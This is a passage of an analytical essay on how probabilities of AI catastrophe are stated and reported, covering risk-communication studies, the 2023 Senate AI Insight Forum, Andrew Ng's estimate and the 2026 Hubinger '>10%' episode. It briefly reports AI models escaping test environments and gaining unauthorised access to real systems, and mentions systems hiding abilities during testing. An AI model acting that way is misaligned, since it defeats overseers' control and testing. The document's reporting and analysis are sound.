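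Readers may not notice how wide a stated range is, however. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people's impression of how uncertain the figure was did not reliably change. In the climate experiment, by contrast, people who saw narrower ranges beside the panel's terms gave narrower ranges themselves, typically 11 percentage points wide instead of 23 for "very likely". The results may differ because the climate readers had to state a range, while the others only had to say how uncertain the number seemed.

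The last of the five experiments took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on employment. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* notes that no change in trust was statistically significant there. AI Impacts, whose own surveys report probabilities of catastrophe, concludes that communicators should give the public numbers for uncertainty. The advice is reasonable for measured quantities, but as AI Impacts acknowledges, the study did not test probabilities that express beliefs. Statisticians can count unemployment, and a range around their estimate describes the limits of a known method, whereas Ord's range was a judgement about an estimate that was itself a judgement.

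### Moderate odds and extinction

None of these experiments tested how people respond to a probability of extinction from AI. The probabilities in the hostage scenario were mostly between 35% and 80%, and the climate panel's terms summarise a large body of measurements and models. Estimates of AI catastrophe are usually lower, are based on much less evidence, and concern a far worse outcome.

Each of these differences could change how people react. The public's estimates of extinction risk from AI fell sharply when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. People with such unstable views might be easily influenced by any number they read, or they might ignore the number because a 1% and a 5% chance of extinction sound equally frightening. Experiments about hostage rescues and unemployment figures can't show which is more likely.

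Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiment on analytic confidence is more relevant here, because its participants took account of how well founded a probability was. But they were given an explicit description of the evidence, while a newspaper reader who sees "10% chance of extinction" has to guess what the number is based on.

A direct test would give randomly chosen readers the same warning about AI in one of three forms: "a small but real chance" of extinction, a 5% chance, or a 5% chance with a note that other informed people's estimates run from below 0.01% to above 90%. Researchers would then ask the readers how strong the evidence seemed and which policies they supported. If the plain 5% made the evidence seem stronger than the words did, the critics would be right about false precision. If the note removed that effect, people could keep publishing the numbers with the range of opinion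 beside them.

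## Stated probabilities in hearings and official reports, 2023 to August 2026

On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, asked seventeen people for their p(doom). Nearly three years later, during the online panic of September 2026, Axios described the term as a "gut-level question for lawmakers". The people Schumer asked also submitted written statements, and the senators later published their conclusions, so readers can compare what the participants said when asked for a number, what they chose to write, and what the senators did with the answers.

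Schumer had decided that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI, so he and three other senators, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, hosted nine private meetings called AI Insight Forums. The eighth was about "doomsday scenarios". Participants included Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, investors, and people from unions and research groups. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any part of that meeting.

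### Thirty seconds each

The fullest account is in Miller (2023), *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. Schumer began by asking everyone to state, in thirty seconds or less, their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence. Seventeen such answers would take at most eight and a half minutes of the roughly two-hour meeting.

The question had the defects King complained about a few months later. Miller mentions no definition of either term and no time limit. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* explained p(doom) as the probability of AGI being "disastrous for humanity", which might mean extinction or something much milder. It is also unclear whether participants were supposed to assume AGI would be built. Someone who doubted that it would arrive this century could have answered 1% or 50%, depending on whether they made that assumption.

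People in the room told Axios that the answers were "all over the place" and that some participants declined to give one. Three participants described their responses to Miller:

- **Malo Bourgon**, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a figure somewhere in the double digits but saw little use in making it exact. He said that a coin flip, two heads in a row and Russian roulette would all be unacceptable odds. Those are 50%, 25% and about 17%.
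- **Stuart Russell** rejected the question. He said that doom is "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people are not forecasting the weather but deciding what will happen.
- **Hodan Omaar**, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave no number. She said that her range was about the same as for other hypothetical but unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

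Russell's objection is valid against a single overall figure, which mixes a forecast of what AI would do with a forecast of what legislators will do about it. But decision-makers still need probabilities. Schumer could have asked the participants how likely catastrophe would be with and without a licensing law for AI developers. The difference would have shown how much they expected the law to reduce the risk.

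Bourgon's answer shows that if every probability above 10% justifies the same drastic action, there is no point in arguing over whether the right one is 17% or 50%. This reasoning works only among people who already agree that the risk is large, but several people in the room said their p(doom) was zero.

Russell told Miller that the people who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI, including employees of AI companies and investors in them. Russell was recalling a private meeting he took part in, and he disagreed with the people he was describing. Even if he remembered correctly, money may not have shaped their answers, since people who already think AI is safe have more reason to invest in it.

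A probability of exactly zero is also a strange thing to believe, since no evidence could raise it. In a thirty-second answer, "zero" probably meant "too small to discuss". A senator couldn't tell whether that meant one in a thousand or one in a billion, and those probabilities could call for different policies.

Journalists' accounts of the later discussion differ on what divided the participants. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, some were convinced that AGI threatened humanity's existence, while others doubted that it would exist in the near term. But Okezue Bell, who runs the technology organisation Fidutam, told Miller that a more contentious issue was whether AGI should be the main worry. Bell thought that discrimination and disinformation could grow into much larger dangers if nobody dealt with them now. Someone who doubted near-term AGI and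 someone who shared Bell's view could both give a low p(doom) for AGI, and, as with Wallace's review of Carlsmith, readers could not tell the reason from the total.

### What the participants wrote

Bourgon (2023) explains in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that participants had to submit statements of up to five pages before the meeting. Schumer asked his question later, so a statement without a number was not a refusal to answer him. Such statements do indicate what participants thought would persuade senators when they had time to choose their words.

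The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* contains statements from fifteen participants, including the best-known people on each side of the debate. Among those best-known people, only Ng, who thought the risk was negligible, gave a probability of catastrophe. The most worried described the risk in words rather than numbers.

Bourgon used the strongest words. He wrote that if developers build smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to align it, the "most likely outcome" is human extinction, which in ordinary usage suggests a probability above 50%. This is compatible with the looser double-digit figure he gave aloud, because the written claim is conditional. He also wrote that alignment was probably solvable with enough time, and asked for an international coalition whose members would agree not to build such systems until scientists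 thought it was safe. His overall p(doom) could be much lower than 50% if he thought governments might do this.

In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) called catastrophic outcomes "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He also admitted that people can be only so confident about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory. Alexander soon cited him for a 20% risk, but Bengio did not give the senators that figure in his statement. Readers could easily have taken "a distinct possibility" to mean anything from 5% to 40%.

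Bengio's main proposal was that developers of potentially catastrophic systems should have to show that they would be safe before fully training or releasing them, as drug companies must do with new medicines. Russell (2023) made a similar proposal in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, also citing nuclear power and aviation. A government that followed their advice could act without first establishing that the risk was 20%, but it would have to decide what evidence of safety to accept, which is also hard. Russell proposed starting with plainly unacceptable behaviour, such as a system copying itself onto other computers or revealing classified information, though he acknowledged that a system could avoid all of this and still do harm.

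The sceptics mostly attacked the evidence, not the size of anyone's estimate. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023), a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained that people predict the end of humanity with "minimal or no data". He feared that the predictions would lead to rules against open-source AI. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023), who directs the research institute Data & Society, called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". She contrasted them with nuclear weapons, whose effects on people and cities were known when politicians acted to limit the weapons.

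Haven did not want governments to ignore the possibility of disaster. She argued that laws against present harms, such as biased medical software, would establish testing and reporting that could also reveal new dangers. Her argument resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that do some good across a range of estimates, and it has a similar weakness. A law aimed at biased software might do little about a system that hides its abilities during testing.

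Omaar (2023) developed the comparison with particle accelerators. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, newspapers reported fears that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and Omaar thought that stopping the research would have been a mistake. But the safety of one machine is little evidence about the safety of a different technology. Some experts warn about AGI and others dismiss the danger, and since policymakers can't know who is right, she thought they had to prepare for either possibility. She suggested an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define AGI, test for signs of it and plan what to do if anyone built it.

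She was less keen on an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Researchers understand the mechanisms of climate change well, while research on AI safety is young, so a panel might produce only a "brittle consensus". The same worry applies to any official probability of AI catastrophe, because a committee's agreement on 5%, for example, wouldn't add to the evidence its members already had.

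### Measurements of what AI systems can do

The participants who worked most closely with AI systems gave the senators another kind of number. Rocco Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, had tested whether language models could help somebody make a biological weapon. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (Casagrande, 2023) describes several dozen questions about every stage of the process, from obtaining a pathogen to releasing it. The testers asked the models each question at least ten times because the answers varied. The models answered almost all of the questions correctly at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly every time.

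In another test, the company asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times and included versions that simulated earlier models. These did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study a year earlier would have found little risk, and that one a year later might find models that could really help an attacker. In a separate exercise with the research organisation RAND, teams planned an attack on paper. Those with a language model did better at operational planning than those with only the internet, but not significantly better at the science. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because there were few teams.

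These results are much better founded than a p(doom) because other people can repeat the questions and compare the scores of new models. But they measure only a model's ability, and the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, whether they can do the laboratory work, and whether somebody stops them. Casagrande gave no probability for these other factors.

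OpenAI and Anthropic also preferred measurement. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, wrote that OpenAI wanted to move from hypothetical scenarios to "data-driven predictions of catastrophic risk". In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2023) described the company's plan to require stricter precautions as its models became more capable of causing large-scale devastation. Neither said how likely such devastation was. Kaplan noted that almost everyone who has thought their work might be among the biggest developments in history has been wrong, but he still thought there was enough evidence to prepare seriously.

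### Andrew Ng's one in ten million

Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, wrote that he could see no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023), he estimated the risk over the next 100 years by the same general method as Carlsmith, with three steps:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. For example, it might decide that this is the best way to cut carbon emissions. He gave this a chance of less than 0.1%.
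2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice the rogue system and raise the alarm or stop it. He gave this less than 1%.
3. The rogue system acquires the means to kill everyone, perhaps by getting hold of nuclear weapons or manipulating the people who control them. He gave this less than 1%.

Multiplying the three limits gives 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million. Ng wrote that at that rate, AI would be expected to wipe out humanity in about a billion years. He presented the calculation as a hypothetical example of the method, with debatable assumptions, but he believed the risk was vanishingly small.

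His figure is half of Thorstad's and 1/500,000 of Carlsmith's original 5%, although they were estimating somewhat different things. Carlsmith's estimate covered permanent loss of power by 2070, which could happen without anyone being killed.

The objection about correlation that applies to Carlsmith also applies to the last two steps. A top system might go rogue because of a flaw in a training method that every developer uses. Its rivals would then probably have the same flaw, and the chance that they fail to stop it could be closer to 50% than 1%. Changing that figure alone to 50% would raise the total to 1 in 200,000. But even if the last two steps were certain, the total would be only 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of Ord's estimate for AI. Most of the disagreement between Ng and the people who worry must therefore be about his first step.

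Ng's support for the first step is weak. He wrote that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm, and he cited Narayanan and Kapoor for the view that these systems are good at avoiding accidental harm. As with Thorstad's question to GPT-4o, a system can know what people want without being motivated by it. Evidence about 2023 systems is also a poor basis for an estimate that covers a century.

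Ng thought that AI scientists who gave higher numbers were making a mistake the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had described. When asked about the chance of a tsunami in California, people picture a tsunami and overestimate the probability. Ng thought that averaging the scientists' opinions would not correct this. He also listed incentives to exaggerate: large companies could use fear to get rules that keep out smaller competitors, charities could raise money, and individuals could earn speaking fees. Participants told Miller that the room quickly rejected the suspicion about large companies. Russell and Ng each suspected that self-interest explained the other side's probabilities.

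Ng also used his number to argue that Congress should regulate uses of AI, such as medical devices, and leave the underlying technology alone. Under the method Jones applied to AI, the case for that policy depends heavily on the number. For 340 million Americans, a risk of 1 in 10 million means 34 expected deaths. If each life is valued at $10 million, removing the whole risk for a century would be worth $340 million, so almost any national restriction on AI would cost more than it was worth. With a 5% risk of extinction, the same calculation gives $170 trillion.

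Despite his scepticism, Ng asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to work out how AI might cause each kind of harm, and to require them to estimate the chances. He thought this would show which worries were realistic. The exercise could show which steps towards harm people disagree about, as a similar exercise did for Carlsmith's reviewers. But officials would have no past cases or theory to help them decide whether the first step deserved 0.1% or 40%, and an agency's name might make the estimate look better founded than it was.

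### What the senators did afterwards

The question does not appear in Schumer's prepared remarks. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he promised a discussion of the risks in "concrete and sober terms" and asked participants to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear power. His *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) listed four points he thought everyone could agree on. One was that alignment research was the key to reducing existential risk and that the federal government should help ensure it happened quickly. He did not say how high the participants thought that risk was.

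Afterwards, he confirmed to Axios that p(doom) had come up but declined to give his own figure. He also said that some participants had been less alarmed than he had expected. The round of answers may have contributed to this impression, although the two hours of discussion probably contributed more. Either way, his impression was of seventeen people whom the senators had chosen. If Russell was right that it was investors who said zero, a group with fewer investors would have seemed more alarmed.

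Young drew a different lesson, telling the Washington Examiner that it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday" and "not doomsday", but that there were many gradations in between. He wanted a vocabulary for them and a "methodology for measuring the different risk levels". A p(doom) can't provide either, because it sorts outcomes into only two categories. The MIT and Queensland study came closer by having experts divide their probability among five levels of harm.

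In May 2024, the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for legislation based on all nine forums. It contains no probability of catastrophe. The introduction mentions "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios", but the list of meetings gives the eighth forum the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

The senators explained part of their caution by writing that there was great uncertainty about whether AI would reach AGI and no wide agreement on what the term means. They therefore asked Senate committees to define AGI with the help of experts, to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and to base policy on the result. Defining AGI first is sensible, because a probability of an undefined event can't guide anyone. But the senators didn't clearly ask how likely the harm would be if AGI arrives, a step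 that Ord's estimate included.

In the meantime, they preferred rules based on what AI systems can do. They wanted standard methods for testing systems and a framework for deciding when developers should have to test a system before releasing it. Where tests couldn't measure an ability directly, they wanted committees to look for substitutes. This approach resembles Casagrande's evidence much more than the answers to Schumer's opening question.

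It also lets people with very different p(doom)s support the same rule. Bourgon and Omaar could both want to know whether a model can help a novice make a virus. But somebody still has to decide how much of an ability is too much, and that depends on how likely the ability is to cause a disaster. The senators left that decision to others. The most prominent number in their roadmap is a spending target of at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI innovation, which they took from an earlier national commission.

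### Warnings without numbers

A well-known warning from AI experts earlier that year also gave no probabilities. The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), published in May by the Center for AI Safety, a private non-profit, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many experts shared them. Russell quoted the whole sentence in his statement to the senators.

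Leaving out a probability helped the statement attract a wide range of prominent signatories. The Center for AI Safety lists Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Ted Lieu, a member of Congress. Shane Legg, who in 2011 had wavered between 5% and 50%, could sign without choosing a figure. A statement that the risk was at least 10% would have excluded anyone who thought it was 3%, even if they wanted the same policies.

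The drawback was that signatories could mean different things by the statement. The security expert Bruce Schneier later wrote on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than the word "extinction". That comparison is also vague. Ord estimated that AI was a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and three times as likely as an engineered pandemic. But someone who thought AI less dangerous than either could also want governments to treat all three as priorities.

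The statement gave legislators good evidence that serious people were worried, as intended, but it did not help them decide how much to spend or which restrictions to accept. A reader who agreed with all of it could still support either Bourgon's international ban or a modest research grant.

Legislators have nevertheless used verbal warnings as reasons for major proposals. On 25 July 2023, Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a Senate subcommittee. The person who compiled *partial transcript of recent senate hearing discussing ai x-risk* had expected only a handful of relevant quotations and was surprised by how much the hearing dealt with existential risk. In the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, a senator told the witnesses that they had given "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers, including possible human extinction.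 The senator had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency that would both enforce rules and invest in countermeasures against AI systems that escape control.

Bengio used a similar approach in Canada. In testimony to a House of Commons committee, recorded on openparliament.ca, he said that "nobody has a crystal ball" and that AI researchers disagreed about scenarios ranging from fantastically good to human extinction. He argued that governments should pay for research to "see through this fog" and should make sure to avoid the catastrophic cases. Friedman and Zeckhauser's work supports this argument from responsiveness. If more research could change the estimate, it is worth funding whether the present estimate is 2% or 20%. Avoiding the catastrophic cases could cost far more, so the difference between 2% and 20% would matter to that decision.

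Officials have occasionally given numbers of their own. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, put her p(doom) at 15%. *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025) mentions this as a sign of how far the habit had spread beyond Silicon Valley. Her figure is three times the median among AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, but it has no specified outcome or time period, and the article doesn't link it to any decision by her agency. It shows that a senior regulator took the danger seriously, but not that she had evidence the researchers lacked.

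Gounardes and Bores (2025), the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, a state bill on AI safety, argued in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* that the state should act because the people who know AI best kept raising the alarm. They cited a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI's ability to help create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". Altman's warning carries some weight because it could invite regulation of his own company. But "quite significant" could describe a small increase in a tiny risk or a large increase in a serious one. Test results like Casagrande's would help legislators tell which he meant, as would a probability for a specific event, such as an attack that kills a thousand people within five years.

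## The "more than 10%" statement of September 2026 and the response to it

On the evening of 8 September 2026, AI researcher Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction. Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was right and added that he put the probability at more than 10%.

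Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In seven posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He gave no probability, but wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

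Hubinger confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Newport reproduces the whole reply in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger posted it 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times encoded in the posts' X identification numbers.

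Hubinger's estimate was clearer than many p(doom) estimates. He named the outcome (the death of all humans) and the period (until about September 2036), and made clear that the opinion was his own. But "more than 10%" has no upper limit, and he didn't say what he assumed about how companies and governments would respond. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news report, he also said that current models pose little risk and that his real worry was superintelligence produced by AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. This was the nearest he came to defending the figure, but it explains only which danger he had in mind, not why he put the chance above 10% instead of above 1%.

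His figure is far higher than most forecasts for a similar period. AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median of 1.1% for extinction by 2050, and the AI forecasters Harford describes put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by then at under 5%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) made his figure look more typical by comparing it with the 10% median for losing control of AI in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The survey question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment, so a researcher could have answered 10% while thinking extinction within a decade was very unlikely.

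Other employees supported Coxon, but journalists quoted no numbers from them. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that senior employees are generally the most concerned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

Anthropic's official response was more guarded. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the company told CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". On 13 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, whereas Amodei had just published an essay calling for a controlled pace of development that would not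 require companies to stop training models. As paddo quotes them, neither Amodei nor the company accepted or rejected Hubinger's number. It probably did not shock Amodei, whose own p(doom) Shendruk lists as 10% to 25%.

### How the number changed in retelling

Many journalists reported Hubinger's figure accurately. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept both the "over" and the ten-year period in his headline for Fox Business. CBS News also presented 10% as a minimum in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

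Other writers altered the statement, including Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, on a local San Francisco news site; The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, in *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026); and Chen (2026) in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, on a minor AI news site. So did two critics of the estimate, Shendruk and the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill, who responded in *The contagion of fear* (2026).

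| Version | Probability | Deadline | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's reply | More than 10% | Within the next decade | |
| Maxwell | 10% | Within 10 years | Adds "without proper safeguards" |
| The News International, subheading | More than 10% | "Within the decade" | None |
| Chen, headline | 10% | By 2030 | Gives the number to Coxon |
| Shendruk | More than 10% | By 2030 | None |
| Cantrill | More than 10% | In the next decade | Gives the number to Coxon as well as Hubinger |

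The 2030 deadline comes from attaching Coxon's "end of the decade" to Hubinger's probability, which makes the near-term danger sound much greater. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years to September 2036, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4.4%. It would be lower still if, as Hubinger apparently thinks, the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but changed the date a few lines later. Chen gave the correct speaker and period in a list of key points just below the mistaken headline. "Within the decade" could mean by 2030 or within ten years, although the article in The News International uses "within the next decade".

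Maxwell's condition about safeguards, which was not in Hubinger's reply, changes the meaning in a different way. Someone who reads of a 10% chance of extinction "without proper safeguards" could reasonably conclude that proper safeguards exist and that companies only need to use them. But Hubinger had written that nobody at his company yet had a plan for making superintelligence safe. Maxwell did include Hubinger's view that the current risk is low, which most of the critics left out.

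Losing the words "more than" matters less, but it turns a minimum into an estimate. Hubinger might believe 11% or 60%.

Some journalists didn't report the number. Huamani's (2026) Associated Press story, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, covers Coxon's posts and the summer's security incidents but not Hubinger's estimate.

Deadlines also caused confusion in November, when Pinker attacked *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander co-wrote. Pinker wrote that the authors' most likely year was 2027, about six weeks away, but did not say what they expected to happen then. In the passage he quoted, AI kills humanity in mid-2030.

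### What members of Congress responded to

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, and BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describe the main responses:

- **Mark Kelly**, a Democratic senator, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously".
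- **Ted Cruz**, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing the Commerce Department, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".
- **Anna Paulina Luna**, a Republican representative, asked for a special session of Congress on AI.
- **Ted Lieu**, a Democratic representative, promoted a bipartisan bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems.
- **Ruben Gallego**, a Democratic senator, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, an idea that Lieu had also raised privately with his party's leaders.
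- **Bernie Sanders**, an independent senator, and the Democratic representative **Greg Casar** promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. House Republican leaders also showed little urgency. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres, and the House was due to meet for only four more days before the November elections. Many Democrats were already saying they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. By early December there was no sign that Congress had passed the kill switch, the pause or the ban.

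None of the lawmakers quoted in these two reports mentioned 10%. Solender didn't print the figure either, though he quoted the sentence just before it in Hubinger's reply. The lawmakers seem to have responded to the fear of AI among the people who build it. Sanders made that argument openly on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. The science writer Philip Ball recounts in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that Sanders cited Hinton's Nobel prize and said anybody who didn't listen when the experts themselves were saying this would have to be a "moron".

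The proposals also vary too much to follow from a shared belief in a 10% risk. A select committee that studies AI would be worth having even if the chance of extinction were 0.1% or lower. A ban on superintelligence could impose enormous costs, so the case for a ban depends far more on the size of the risk. Nobody quoted in the reports put Hubinger's figure into a cost-benefit calculation like Jones's.

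The senior Democrat on one House or Senate committee, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong. "Extreme predictions like that", the lawmaker told Solender, usually undermine the credibility of the people who make them. Coxon hadn't given an explicit probability, so the remark doesn't support Isaac King's argument that such probabilities put listeners off. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, one of the measures the warning prompted, because it would save other members' staff from having to learn so much about AI.

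### Arguments against publishing the figure

The critics' most common complaint was that Hubinger's job made a guess sound like a finding. Gold argues that most people who hear "10%" from an "alignment science lead" assume an expert has worked it out. He accepts that technical people can use subjective probabilities to compare and revise their beliefs, but thinks it irresponsible to give the public a number that no evidence supports. Shendruk calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and says reputation takes the place of data. In Vennavally-Rao (2026), *‘Really scary’: Experts weigh in on viral warning*, Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, guesses that Hubinger gave the number for effect. Ball complains that journalists didn't seem curious about how Hubinger had arrived at it.

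Ball's complaint is the most useful of these. A reporter could have asked Hubinger for separate probabilities that someone builds superintelligence by 2036, that people then lose control of it, and that this kills everyone. His answers might still have been guesses, but others could have disputed them one at a time, as Carlsmith's reviewers did.

Gold also objects that Hubinger finished college only in 2019 and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. This objection is in tension with Gold's main argument, that nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes and no data exist. If that is true, thirty more years of work in computing would not make the estimate much better.

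He recommends warning people without a number. Coxon had done so and still drew similar criticism. Cantrill, who builds computers, accused Coxon of spreading fear and demanded extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim. Removing the probability would also make the warning harder to judge. Readers know that Hubinger doesn't mean one chance in a million, but they couldn't rule that out if he had written only that AI "could" kill everyone.

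Cantrill illustrates the harm with a story from his first year at university. He and some friends ran into a crowded computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading. Students panicked and switched their computers off, and some lost their work. When the friends admitted the prank, some students didn't believe them. He concludes that fear spreads faster than any later correction, so technical experts have a duty to be careful with the public's trust. He adds that when many experts are frightened, their number starts to look like evidence, even if they caught the fear from one another.

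The story is better evidence of how alarm spreads than of whether Hubinger behaved badly. Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger seems to believe what he wrote. An expert who expects a disaster also has a duty not to hide it. The second point is stronger, as Hinton's habit of moving his public estimate towards his colleagues' views shows.

Cantrill thinks the risk is small because intelligence alone isn't enough to act in the physical world, where AI can do only what people permit. Incidents that summer complicate this argument. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Ball relays a reply from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI's engineers had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking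 and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She says the company could have stopped the model at any time if anybody had been watching.

Mitchell's explanation makes the incident seem less like a machine escaping human control, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because people can permit things by mistake and careless companies are part of what Coxon was warning about. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction would happen, he pointed to the hacking, but hacking a company is very far from killing eight billion people. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked Coxon whether he had anything else to point to.

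The word "AI" in Hubinger's estimate is also vague. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, describes risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. Everybody's life is exposed here, but he thinks the hazard is undefined. Newport supposed that Hubinger meant AI agents with hacking tools and few restrictions, running for days without supervision, and proposed that companies stop developing them. He doubts that such agents could become superintelligent, but if TMTPost is right, Hubinger meant superintelligence. Newport's proposal might also reduce that risk, since some of the agents he describes can reportedly alter parts of their own code. Even so, the two men could agree on the proposal while estimating the probability of different events.

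Several critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. Shendruk cites a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents, including a fraud that used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Ball lists fraud, child abuse images and political deepfakes, and reports that Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, suggests existential warnings can act as a smokescreen for such dangers. Harford worries about neglected threats outside AI, such as nuclear war and pandemics. None of them measures whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the others. In Vennavally-Rao's Toronto interviews about the warning, people moved easily from extinction to losing their jobs. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it suggests that thinking about one danger can also lead people to think about others.

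The suspicion that the warning was advertising has some basis, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and warning that a technology could end the world implies that it is powerful. But the suspicion fits Coxon poorly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. Hubinger remained an employee, but publicly admitting that the company has no plan for its central safety problem would be an odd way to attract investors. Ball thinks both men were sincere.

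Harford is more interested in what such forecasts are for than in the forecasters' motives. Some people predict things to make conversation, others to attract attention or build a reputation. He retells the story of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France had decided to execute. The king first asked when the astrologer would die, and the astrologer saved himself by answering that he would die three days before the king. Forecasts can also help people make decisions, but Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom)s is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulating AI.

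### More sympathetic assessments

Hinton told the BBC that a 10% estimate was "not unreasonable", but also that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". These remarks are consistent, but they endorse the figure only weakly, because if nobody can calculate the probability, nobody can show that 1%, 10% or 40% is too high. Hinton's reason for concern was that people have never dealt with anything more intelligent than themselves, and that such a system would have many ways to do harm, from designing viruses to launching cyberattacks.

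Paul Christiano, who had given separate percentages for several versions of the question in 2023, this time used words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". "Very near term" sounds more urgent than his earlier answers, which covered the ten years after powerful AI arrives. Without a number, readers can't tell whether his overall estimate had risen above the 22% he once gave for AI takeover or whether he only expected the danger sooner.

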